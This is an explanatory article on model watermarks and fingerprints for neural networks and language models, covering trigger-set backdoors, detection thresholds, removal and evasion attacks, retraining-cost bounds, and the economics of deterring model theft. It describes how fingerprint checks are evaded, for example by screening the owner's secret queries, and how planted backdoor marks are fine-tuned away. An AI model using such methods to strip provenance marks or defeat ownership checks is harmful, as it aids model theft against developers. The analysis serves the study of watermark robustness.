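# Model watermarks and the cost of retraining: when removing a mark is cheaper than building the model

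## What is a model watermark, and what counts as removing it?

A model watermark is a hidden mark that a developer puts into a neural network so that a later check can show where a copy came from. It cannot prevent theft. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes owners using it afterwards, when they find a suspicious model and want to claim it.

Developers want such marks because a model is expensive to train, but the result is a file that is almost free to copy. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which models were leaked or reused without credit, including the Miqu leak and the Llama3-V case of 2024. The same survey distinguishes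 model watermarks from text watermarks, which mark the sentences a language model produces and help to trace documents.

### Weights and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

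Training from scratch starts with random weights. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error in the outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. For a language model, the examples are text cut into word fragments called tokens, and the error is how badly the network predicted the next token. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from weights that somebody has already trained, and it usually needs far fewer examples. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It can work without the other model's weights, because it only requires putting questions to that model and recording the answers.

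### Marks in the weights and marks in behaviour

The first published mark for neural networks sits in the weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, took one layer of an image classifier, averaged its filters into a single list of weights w, and drew up a secret table X of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in row j and adds up the products. A sum of zero or more means 1, and a negative sum means 0. To write the message, the owner adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

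E(w) = E₀(w) + λ E_R(w)

Here E₀ is the error on the task, E_R is a penalty that grows when the extracted bits are wrong, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Training lowers E₀ and E_R together. This works because such networks have more weights than their task needs, so many different settings perform about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also carries the message. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer this way. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy.

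Later schemes carry more data. *SEAL* (2025) describes a mark of up to 1,024 bits for language models, which the owner can read from the intermediate values the network computes on chosen inputs. Reading such marks normally requires access to the suspect model's weights (white-box verification). *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes that this requirement limits their use when the model runs on someone else's server and outsiders can only send it questions.

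A trigger set avoids the difficulty. It is a list of secret inputs to which the marked model gives pre-arranged answers, and the owner checks for the mark by submitting those inputs and looking at the model's answers (black-box verification). Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images, gave each a randomly chosen label such as "automobile", and added two of them to every training batch. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked networks gave the arranged label for all 100 images. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.7 to 93.8%, against 93.4% for a network without the mark. In a language model, the secret inputs are strings of text and the arranged answers are replies that other models would be unlikely to give.

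Some identifying features don't have to be inserted. Every trained network keeps traces of its random starting weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models are related. The internal units of a network have no natural order, so unit 17 of one model should resemble unit 17 of another only if one model descends from the other or both share an ancestor. The test pairs up the most similar units of two models and measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. Among 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), it identified all 69 related pairs. The test traces the descent of weights, not copied knowledge, so it counts a distilled model, which began from its own random weights, as independent of the model it was distilled from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic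 Membership Inference* (2025) presents a comparable test that doesn't require the suspect model's weights.

Researchers use the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues note that the same trigger technique is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one publication and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They reserve "fingerprint" for natural features, while Xu and colleagues use it for both natural and inserted ones. In the wider usage, which is handier, a fingerprint is any feature that identifies a model, and a watermark is a fingerprint that somebody inserted.

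### How many matches justify an accusation?

An unrelated model will give some of the arranged answers by chance, so the owner needs a threshold, the minimum number of matches required for an accusation.

Suppose a trigger set has 100 secret questions with ten possible answers each, and the owner drew the arranged answers at random. An unrelated model has a 1/10 chance of matching each one, so it gets about 10 right. In tests by Adi and colleagues, an unmarked network got 7 right with ten possible answers and 1 right with 100 possible answers, where about 1 is expected by chance.

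This reasoning holds even if a model spreads its answers unevenly over strange inputs, because the owner draws the expected answers at random, as Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. Real networks do answer unevenly. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed ten million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, and more than 99% of them landed in one class, while five of the ten classes never came up. If a network calls every strange image a frog, it matches only the questions for which the owner drew "frog", which is still one in ten on average.

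The number of accidental matches M therefore follows the binomial distribution, the one that governs repeated coin tosses, here with a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The chance of m or more matches is

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(100−j), summed over j from m to 100,

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick j questions out of 100. This works out as follows.

| Matches out of 100 | Chance that an unrelated model does this well or better |
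|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 20 | 1 in 500 |
| 25 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 28 | 1 in 2.9 million |

The right threshold depends on how many models the owner means to check. Twenty matches look like strong evidence against a single model, but an owner who screens 10,000 public models with a threshold of 20 will accuse about 20 innocent developers. Raising the threshold to 28 brings the expected number of false accusations in that search well below one, and an intact copy, with its 100 matches, still clears it easily. Something near 28 seems a reasonable minimum for an accusation.

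In tests by Poursiami and colleagues, false alarms were about as frequent as the formula predicts. The tests used lightweight classifiers for small devices and 50 secret inputs. For ten classes, the formula requires at least 11 matches to keep the false alarm rate within 1%, and 14 to keep it within 0.1%. The team ran 36,000 checks per data set on models that did not carry the key being checked. With a threshold of 11 matches, the formula predicts false alarms in 0.94% of checks, and the measured rates on the two ten-class data sets were 0.93% and 0.97%.

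Other published thresholds are lower and need to be read with care. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks to estimate a threshold of about 15 matches in 100 for the scheme of Adi and colleagues. That threshold has a false alarm rate of 5%, which is better suited to comparing schemes than to accusing someone of theft. Choi and colleagues set the threshold at 14 in 100 for a one-in-ten-million chance of a false alarm. The binomial formula gives 29 for that chance, and it predicts that an unrelated model would reach 14 about one time in eight. Their figure is based on the measured answers of one particular network, and an owner can't assume that a stranger's model would answer in the same way.

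The same logic applies to marks made of bits, where each bit has a one-half chance of matching by accident. In *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021), a 64-bit mark needs 44 correct bits for the probability of an accidental match to fall below 0.003. Language models that answer in free text have no fixed list of options, so the owner has to measure how often unrelated models produce the arranged reply and decide whether only the exact wording counts or a keyword is enough.

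These safeguards protect against coincidence, but not against a dishonest accuser, who could query someone else's model first and then present its answers as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, a sealed record of the questions and answers that nobody can alter later. An accuser could still design inputs that many independent models will answer the same way, and *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) reports false claims that succeeded under realistic thresholds against every scheme tested. Choi and colleagues address this by computing the inputs from a secret seed with a one-way function, so the accuser cannot design them.

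### Removal and evasion

The threshold also determines how many of the 100 arranged answers a thief must spoil to remove the mark. If the threshold is 28, the thief must spoil at least 73, and the mark counts as removed even if the other 27 survive. A stricter standard of proof raises the threshold, which makes the thief's work a little easier.

A successful removal must make the model fail the watermark test while keeping it useful. Setting all the weights to zero would erase the mark, but it would also destroy the model. Lukas and colleagues therefore require that the number of matches fall below the threshold and that the altered model lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy compared with the marked one. The drop in performance is the capability loss. The five-point limit is a convention, and a generous one, because a thief who took a model because it was the best available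 might find that losing five points defeats the purpose.

Lukas and colleagues also count it as removal when someone trains a new model on the marked model's outputs and the mark doesn't carry over. In a cost comparison, this is better treated as an alternative to stealing the model, since someone who can only query the model can do it too.

Evasion leaves the mark in the model but keeps the owner's test from detecting it. Someone who runs a stolen model on a server can screen the queries it receives or alter its answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested this against ten schemes for language models. For eight of them, none of the secret queries verified any longer, and for the other two the failure rates were 94% and 65%. The models stayed useful to ordinary users throughout. Unlike removal, evasion stops working once the owner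 or a court obtains the model file, because the mark is still there to be detected. But where the owner can only send queries, a mark may give little protection even if it is very expensive to remove.

### Counting the cost

To say whether removal is expensive one needs a unit. Computing work comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and for language models a simple estimate of the total is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

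The six is the approximate number of operations training performs on each weight for each token. Producing the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. The estimate ignores some of the work that grows with the length of the text. It also doesn't apply to standard image classifiers, which use the same weight at many places in a picture. For those, researchers tend to report training time in hours on a given processor.

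Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three and a half days on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If a thief can strip the mark by fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens, that takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 25 minutes on the same processor. The removal ratio, which is the cost of removal divided by the cost of retraining, is then 0.005 when measured in compute. The number of parameters cancels out, so for this kind of attack the compute ratio equals the ratio of the two token counts.

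The removal cost of a mark is the cost of the cheapest method that works, so a high ratio for one method proves little if a cheaper one exists. Zhu and colleagues still recognised a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of what the original had received. But they also point out that renumbering the model's internal units defeats that version of their test, even though it takes almost no computation and leaves the outputs unchanged. They built a second version to withstand renumbering.

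As Adi and colleagues observe, an adversary with enough computing power and data can train an accurate, unmarked model from scratch. No watermark can prevent this, so the retraining standard requires that removing a watermark cost at least as much as training an equivalent model without the stolen one.

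## Why can no watermark protect beyond the cost of retraining?

A thief who has the owner's data and computing power can train a new model from random weights and present it for inspection instead of the stolen one. The new model is as accurate as the marked one. The watermark test should not flag it, because a test that did would also flag models that honest developers had trained themselves. With a threshold of 28 matches in 100, the chance of the new model being flagged is 1 in 2.9 million. Removing a watermark therefore never has to cost more than retraining.

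A better watermark doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the mark works. It assumes only that the thief can repeat the training and that the test rarely accuses an unrelated model. The owner can make retraining more expensive, for instance by keeping the training data secret, but the mark still can't protect beyond that higher cost. If the test often accused unrelated models, it would be worthless as evidence.

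Anyone who claims that a watermark can't be removed must therefore assume some limit on the attacker. Adi and colleagues limit the attacker's time. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) excludes attackers who know enough to train their own unmarked model. An attacker with plenty of data and computing power would have little reason to steal a model.

### Persistency

Adi and colleagues call a mark's resistance to removal "persistency". In their set-up a function f gives the correct label for every input, and the attacker can query f freely, which amounts to having as much training data as time allows. A model is ε-accurate if it gets at most a fraction ε of inputs wrong. Now suppose that an algorithm A takes the marked model, runs for time t, and returns an ε-accurate model without the mark. The mark is persistent if the following then holds:

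for every starting model N, A(N) is also ε-accurate after time t.

N can be a network with random weights. An algorithm that turns random weights into an accurate model is a training algorithm, so t is at least as long as training takes, and the stolen model saves the thief no time.

The mark in the earlier fine-tuning example fails this condition. The thief removes it by fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, while the original training used 20 billion. Training random weights on the same 100 million tokens would produce a useless model. The attack works on the marked model but not on N, so the mark is not persistent. Even many failed attacks would not prove that a mark is persistent, since a single attack like this one would disprove it.

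Without a limit on t, no mark would satisfy the definition. An algorithm could measure the accuracy of the model it receives, return the model unchanged if the accuracy is poor, and discard it and train a new one if the accuracy is good. This algorithm removes every mark but leaves a bad N just as bad, so it meets the definition's conditions and violates its conclusion.

Adi and colleagues do intend a limit, t, on running time. If t is shorter than the time anybody needs to train an accurate model, no algorithm can make one from random weights within t, so persistency just means that no algorithm can strip the mark within t. If t is also close to the training time, this is the retraining standard, measured in time. They note that one could instead limit the attacker's access to correct labels, or limit both. They chose time because the cryptographic tools in their scheme are secure only against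 attackers with limited running time.

### The unremovability game

Cryptographers usually define security using a game that an attacker should almost never win. In Adi and colleagues' game, the owner trains a model, draws a secret trigger set, publishes sealed commitments to it, and embeds the mark. The attacker receives the marked model, the commitments and access to f, and wins by returning a model that is about as accurate as the original but fails the owner's test. A scheme is unremovable if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of winning. An attacker is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n⁵⁰, and a chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power.

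No scheme can meet this requirement, because the same definitions treat training as a polynomial-time algorithm. An attacker can therefore ignore the marked model, run the training algorithm and submit the resulting model. The definitions allow this attack, and it succeeds almost every time.

Adi and colleagues make the repair in the proof of their main theorem, by limiting the attacker's time. The theorem lists a commitment scheme and a persistent backdoor (a trained-in response to secret inputs) as its ingredients, and has no time limit. In the proof, they assume that nobody can produce an accurate model in time t, which is far below the time their training procedure needs, and they consider only attackers who take about time t.

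The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an attacker can strip the mark. The commitments hide their contents so well that even unlimited computing power would reveal practically nothing. Replacing them, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set therefore barely changes the attacker's success, so the attacker must be able to strip the backdoor using only the model and f. By persistency, the same procedure then produces an accurate model from any starting point in about time t, contradicting the assumption that this is impossible.

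The proof usefully shows that publishing the commitments adds no weakness. But it assumes that the mark is hard to remove, which is also its conclusion. The result covers only attackers who use far less than the training time, so it gives no assurance against one who uses half of it. The time limit must also be a specific one below the training time, because merely requiring the attacker to run in polynomial time always allows retraining.

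### A definition with two budgets

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, put the limit into the definition. They treat watermarking as an exchange between an owner and a suspect, for classifiers that answer yes or no. The owner produces a model f and a list of queries, the suspect receives both, and the suspect returns answers. The marked model answers the secret queries wrongly, so the mark shows up as errors, and a suspect who gets more than a fraction 2ε of the queries wrong looks like a thief. Budgets are circuit sizes, meaning numbers of logic gates, which correspond roughly to running time on a machine that does one thing at a time. The owner has budget S_A and the thief S_B. A watermark must then meet four conditions:

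- **Correctness:** the marked model f has an error of at most ε on ordinary inputs.
- **Uniqueness:** some suspect with budget S_A answers the queries with an error of at most 2ε. This stands for somebody who trained a model from scratch.
- **Unremovability:** every suspect with budget S_B has an error above 2ε, even with f in hand.
- **Undetectability:** no suspect with budget S_B can reliably tell the secret queries from ordinary inputs.

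The retraining ceiling exists because S_B must be smaller than S_A. If S_B were as large as S_A, someone who trained a model from scratch would be among the suspects who must fail, but uniqueness requires that person to pass. Formally, the from-scratch suspect passes with probability at least c, and every suspect within S_B passes with probability at most s. Since s is smaller than c, the from-scratch suspect cannot be within S_B.

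The test also does not depend on how a suspect obtained a model. Everyone working within S_B has to fail, including an honest developer who never used f. To avoid accusing such people, the owner must set S_B below the resources that any honest training run would need.

Głuch and colleagues construct an example of a watermark, but its guarantee falls far short of the limit set by retraining. The inputs are 100d² numbered points, where d is large. Exactly d of them, in no pattern, have the label +1. The owner collects on the order of d/ε labelled points, picks some of the +1 points as secret queries, and trains the model to label them −1. The stated guarantee holds against thieves with a budget of d/100. Ignoring constants, that is ε/100 of the owner's budget, or less than 1/800 for the error rates the result allows.

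Even this guarantee looks doubtful, because the proof of uniqueness seems to have a gap. The secret queries all have the true label +1. An independent developer with the owner's budget would have seen almost none of those points in training and would have no pattern from which to infer their labels. The developer's model would therefore get them wrong too, and would be mistaken for a stolen copy.

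### The rule of T and T squared

The main theorem of Głuch and colleagues is more general. For every learnable classification task, at least one of three things exists: a watermark in the sense above, an adversarial defence, or a transferable attack. An adversarial defence is a way to publish a model and then either answer hostile queries well or detect that they are hostile. A transferable attack is a set of queries that look ordinary and fool everyone within a given budget, whichever model they trained.

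From this they draw the rule of thumb that a defender with a budget of about T² can build a defence against an adversary with budget T, whenever such a defence exists under their assumptions. If a procedure with budget T² fails, they take that as evidence that a transferable attack exists.

In a watermark dispute, the rule's adversary is the owner, who sends the hostile queries. The defender is the thief, who wants to answer those secret queries correctly. The rule does not measure what it takes to remove a watermark. A thief who needed T² to answer the queries would be far better off retraining for T.

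The square comes from the proof. Głuch and colleagues set up a game in which each side picks a circuit of size s. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only about s log s circuits, and a single circuit containing the whole mixture has size roughly s², up to logarithmic factors. So the gap reflects how large a circuit must be to write down a good strategy this way, and nobody measured it on an actual attack.

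In the formal theorem, the owner's budget is S, and the task must be learnable with a budget of order √S/log S. When the theorem yields a watermark, the mark resists thieves whose budget is a vanishing fraction of √S/log S. So if training takes about T operations, the owner uses about T² on the mark, and it resists thieves who use much less than T. For the one-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, T is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If we count each gate as one FLOP and ignore the logarithms, the owner would need about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which would take the same processor about 10¹⁸ years.

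The probabilities in the theorem are weak too. The marked model only has to be accurate with a probability of 42%. Someone who trained from scratch passes the test at least 87.5% of the time, but a thief within the limit may pass up to 79% of the time. The theorem also guarantees the same one of its three outcomes for only a third of problem sizes.

In a follow-up, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove that when one side has a quadratic advantage in resources, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence. Watermarks are no longer needed as a separate option, because a watermark of this kind already yields a transferable attack. Its queries defeat every suspect within the thief's budget who holds the marked model, and a suspect without the model can do no better. Watermarks may still exist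 for many tasks, but the theorem no longer shows that any task must have one.

The proof depends on each input having a single correct label, so that when two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. In a generative task, such as writing text, two different answers can both be good. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that, under cryptographic assumptions, has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the advantage is somewhat less than quadratic. Whether every generative task has one or the other at a quadratic advantage is an open question. These theorems therefore do not apply directly to language models that answer in free text.

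### Why this is weaker than cryptographic security

The designer of an encryption scheme chooses how much more work an attacker must do than a user. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A thousand processors of the kind in the earlier example, testing one key per operation, would need about 27 trillion years to try them all.

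The same thousand processors could repeat the training of the one-billion-parameter model in about five minutes. The owner of a watermark has no equivalent of the extra bit. A thief with enough money can train an equal model without the watermark, so no watermark can force the thief to spend more than that training costs. To double that limit, the owner has to build a model that costs twice as much to train.

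Asymptotic definitions also leave out the removal ratio. Dividing a running time by 200 doesn't change whether it is polynomial, so these definitions don't distinguish a mark that a thief can strip with 0.5% of the training compute from one that takes the full 100%, even though the first is useless to an owner and the second is the best possible. The ratio has to come from measurements or from a proof with explicit constants.

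### What remains unproved for real networks

Retraining puts a firm upper limit on the cost of removal. Adi and colleagues assume the persistency of their trigger-set scheme rather than proving it, so the scheme has no comparable lower limit. In a comparison of published schemes, Głuch and colleagues list it as having no formal guarantee of unremovability. A proof would have to rule out every algorithm, known or unknown, that starts from the marked weights and removes the mark for less than the cost of training.

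*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) treats watermark removal as a yes-or-no problem for a computer. A program that checks whether two networks are equivalent can show that one attempt by a thief has failed, but it can't show that every attempt would. An unmarked model of equal quality certainly exists, because retraining produces one, so an owner needs to know how little a thief can spend to find one.

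Adi and colleagues tested persistency only against fine-tuning. They let the attacker use as many examples and as many passes through the data as the original training had. Networks that had learned the trigger set from the start kept roughly all of their arranged answers. Networks that had learned it after ordinary training were more fragile. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, they lost a large share of the answers when the attacker reset the output layer and then retrained every layer. This is decent evidence about one family of attacks when the attacker has ample data and compute, but persistency is a claim about all attacks.

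*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, a 2025 evaluation, reports that fine-tuning erodes backdoor watermarks, but that further training on the original data can restore them, in some conditions to 100% of the arranged answers. This is probably because fine-tuning had left the weights close to where they started. Further training did not restore the mark in models that an attacker had trained on the marked model's outputs. An owner who obtains a suspect file could therefore train it further on the original data before testing it, which would make some cheap removals fail. However, the recovery is often partial, and it depends on the fine-tuning not having moved the weights too far.

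## When does it pay to steal a model and strip its mark?

A removable mark can still prevent a theft if removing it costs more than the thief stands to gain. The thief's costs also include getting hold of the weights and the risk of punishment. Economists and security researchers have modelled such costs for burglars and hackers, and their models need only small changes to cover stolen weights.

### Punishment as a cost

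Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and p the probability of conviction, the offender expects

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. For someone indifferent to risk, U is just the sum itself, and the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. The product p × f is the expected penalty. Prison fits in too, because Becker converts a sentence into lost earnings plus the value the offender places on freedom.

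A 60% chance of losing $200 million and a 10% chance of losing $1.2 billion both give an expected penalty of $120 million. A cautious person fears the second more, and someone who likes risk fears the first more. Becker cites two studies of seven felonies in American states, which found that the likelihood of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the sentence did. On Becker's theory, this means the offenders liked risk. If model thieves resemble them, an owner gains more from a mark that makes detection more likely than from a heavier fine. But a company with assets to lose may be much more cautious than those offenders.

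### The cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. For a watermark, this is the removal cost R. If most thieves would need $50 million to strip a mark but one specialist can do it for $1 million, R is $1 million.

Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who wants money, provided the adversary cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

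Schechter proposes measuring the cost to break a system by offering rewards. A developer pays for every weakness that anyone reports, repairs it, and continues until the reports stop. The cost to break is then at least as high as the reward, since anyone able to find a weakness for less would have claimed it. The owner of a watermark could similarly offer a reward for stripping the mark from a test model. An unclaimed reward of $1 million would be decent evidence that R exceeds $1 million but little evidence that R exceeds $80 million, and few owners would offer a reward that large.

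The cost to break is only part of the risk. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) lists it alongside the number of potential adversaries, their incentive to attack and the risk they take by attacking.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, and most of them come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, attribute this to the attacker's need to make a profit on average, counting the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

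Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts and C covers every cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into money. Turning access into money is often the hardest step. A thief with a stolen bank password can move money, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers. The thief therefore needs an accomplice to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible transfer, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers.

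The most profitable uses of a stolen model will often be the easiest to detect. A thief who sells access to the model also lets the owner submit the trigger set and check for the watermark. Using the model only internally is safer but brings in no customers.

In another respect, the comparison with mass cybercrime understates the risk of model theft. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who puts effort into individual victims needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few hands. Bank customers mostly look alike to an outsider, but the most capable AI models belong to a few well-known companies, so a thief can easily identify valuable targets.

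### The deterrence inequality

Suppose a model is worth V to the thief, whose cheapest other route to an equal model costs A, the replacement cost. A thief who values the model at $300 million and could get an equal one for $100 million would have bought or built it anyway, so stealing saves $100 million. A thief who values it at only $60 million would have gone without, so stealing brings in $60 million. In both cases the gain is

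G = min(A, V).

The same reasoning appears informally in the watermarking literature. *REFIT* (2019), which presents a removal method, assumes a thief with enough computing power for fine-tuning but too little data to train a good model. A is high for that thief, which makes stealing attractive.

Getting hold of the weights costs the thief T, for instance in bribes or in staff time for a break-in. The thief then has a choice:

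- **Leave the mark in.** The chance of being caught and punished is p₀ and the penalty is F, so the expected cost is p₀F.
- **Strip the mark.** The thief pays R, loses L in capability, and faces a smaller chance p of punishment. The expected cost is R + L + pF.

A rational thief takes the cheaper option, so stealing doesn't pay when

T + min(p₀F, R + L + pF) ≥ G.

The smaller of the two totals is at least G only if both are, so the owner needs two things to be true. Keeping the mark must be risky enough for the thief (T + p₀F ≥ G), and stripping it must be expensive enough (T + R + L + pF ≥ G).

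The chance p is above zero because access logs, witnesses and natural fingerprints can still incriminate a thief who has stripped the inserted mark. The chance p₀ is below one, even if the owner can read the mark perfectly, because the owner has to find and test the stolen copy, and a court has to accept the evidence and be able to enforce a penalty. If the owner finds and tests three in four stolen copies, and courts punish the thief in four out of five of those cases, p₀ is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

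*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) similarly measures the attacker's budget by lost usefulness, training cost, access to data and knowledge of the watermark. It assumes that attackers are usually unwilling to spend as much as retraining would cost. That is reasonable for attackers who remove the mark, but it leaves out thieves who keep the mark in place.

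### Two worked cases

Let G = 100, T = 5, L = 4, p₀ = 0.6 and p = 0.05. These values are illustrative, with dollar amounts in millions. The two cases differ only in the penalty.

| | F = 200 | F = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost if the thief leaves the mark in | 5 + 120 = 125 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Total cost if the thief strips it | 5 + R + 4 + 10 = R + 19 | 5 + R + 4 + 1 = R + 10 |
| R needed to deter the theft | 81 | no R is enough |

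With a penalty of 200, using the model with its mark intact would earn the thief 100 but cost 125. Stripping the mark is the only way to make a profit, and it stops being profitable once R reaches 81. If retraining costs 100 and the removal ratio is 0.005, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, R is 0.5 and the thief makes a profit of about 80.

With a penalty of 20, the thief can leave the mark in, pay 17 in expected costs and keep 83, so even a permanent mark would not deter this theft. R only affects whether the thief strips the mark, which is worth doing if R is below 7.

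Stripping the mark lowers the expected penalty by (p₀ − p)F, so a thief will pay at most (p₀ − p)F − L for it. This formula gives the limit of 7, and with F = 200 it gives 106. Raising the cost of removal above the limit has no further effect on this thief.

Other evidence can provide much of the protection that a mark does. If logs and witnesses gave the owner a 40% chance of a conviction even after the mark was removed, pF would rise from 10 to 80, and R would need to be only 11. Better record-keeping at the company that trained the model may therefore protect it as much as a much stronger watermark would.

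Evasion works in the opposite direction, because it lowers p₀ and leaves R unchanged. With F = 200, the intact mark deters theft only if p₀ is at least 0.475. A thief who lowers p₀ to 0.3 by screening out the owner's secret queries faces a total cost of 65 and makes a profit of 35, however expensive removal is.

### How large is the penalty?

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a court can fine an organisation that steals a trade secret up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research and other reproduction costs the organisation avoided, which are close to the replacement cost A.

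A fine of three times G would be 300 in the worked case, and an intact mark would then deter theft whenever p₀ is at least 95/300, or about 32%. This threshold hardly changes with the price of the model because the fine grows with the gain. However, three times the value is the maximum fine, and a court can collect only from assets it can reach. A shell company with assets of 20 therefore falls under the second worked case, whatever the statute allows. Trade-secret law also protects only secrets, so it is of little use to the owner of an open-weight model.

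Individuals face prison as well. The maximum is 10 years for stealing trade secrets and 15 years for stealing them on behalf of a foreign entity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Which maximum applies can depend on evidence of motive, which a watermark doesn't provide. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a federal judge in California upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets in August 2026 but threw out the espionage charges. The judge found too little proof of deliberate collusion with the Chinese government.

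F can also include penalties from outside the courts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned the same engineer's business network while the engineer appeals the conviction.

### What the retraining standard adds

An owner can deter theft without meeting the retraining standard. In the first case, if retraining costs 100, a mark with R = 81 is enough. The required R falls further when the thief has a cheaper alternative. If the thief could adapt an open-weight model to the same level for 20, G falls to 20 and an R of 1 is enough. The removal ratio is then 0.01, far below the retraining standard, but this thief still has no reason to steal.

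Meeting the standard makes stripping unprofitable for any thief who pays the full removal cost, but it doesn't guarantee deterrence, as the case with a penalty of 20 shows. Retraining is one of the thief's alternatives, so A can't exceed the retraining cost. G can't exceed A, so if R is at least the retraining cost, it is also at least G. The other half of the inequality, T + p₀F ≥ G, depends on detection and punishment, and raising R can't make up for a shortfall there.

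The cost of retraining limits both the cost of removing a mark and the thief's gain from stealing the model. This limit therefore never prevents an owner from making removal unprofitable for a thief who only wants the model. If real marks fail to do so, it is because removing them costs far less than retraining.

### Once the weights are out

After the theft, the thief can't recover T, so only the remaining costs matter in deciding whether to strip the mark and use the model. With F = 200 and R = 81, someone planning a theft expects to break even, but someone who already has the weights faces remaining costs of 95 and gains 5 by going ahead. R has to reach 86 to stop that person.

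The difference is small here because T is small, but it would be large for weights that are hard to steal. If T were 60, an R of 26 would deter anyone planning the theft, but not people who got a copy from somebody else. T is practically zero for everyone who downloads the file after a leak like the Miqu leak, and for customers and hosting companies that hold the weights under a licence. An owner who wants the mark to work in these situations, where security no longer protects the weights, should leave T out of the calculation.

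### Sharing a removal method

So far, one thief has paid the whole removal cost, R. But R combines the one-time cost of developing a method that works with the cost of running it on each model. Suppose that development costs 80 and running costs 1. A lone thief pays 81, which is just enough to deter theft in the first case. If ten thieves with models of similar value share the development cost, each pays 8 + 1 = 9 and makes a profit of 72. If a researcher publishes the method, every later thief pays only 1. This is the exception in Schechter's footnote, but it may well be the usual situation for watermarks, since academics regularly publish removal methods.

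Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, work out what a reusable method is worth. Their thief uses one software flaw against victim after victim until the defenders discover and repair it. If each use has a probability P_d of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect 1/P_d uses, so

value of the method = expected profit per use / P_d.

In the example above, each use earns 100 − 19 − 1 = 80 before development costs. If each use has a one-in-four chance of exposing the method, the method is worth 80 / 0.25 = 320, so developing it pays only if development costs less than that. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the method's value to 160.

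Watermark owners are in a weaker position than the defenders in this model. An intruder in a company's network may set off an alarm, but a thief strips a mark on private computers, and if the removal succeeds, the owner's test finds nothing. P_d is therefore likely to be low. Repair is also harder. A software company can send its customers a patch, but an owner who learns of a removal method can only mark future models differently. The method still works on copies that thieves already have, because those carry the old mark.

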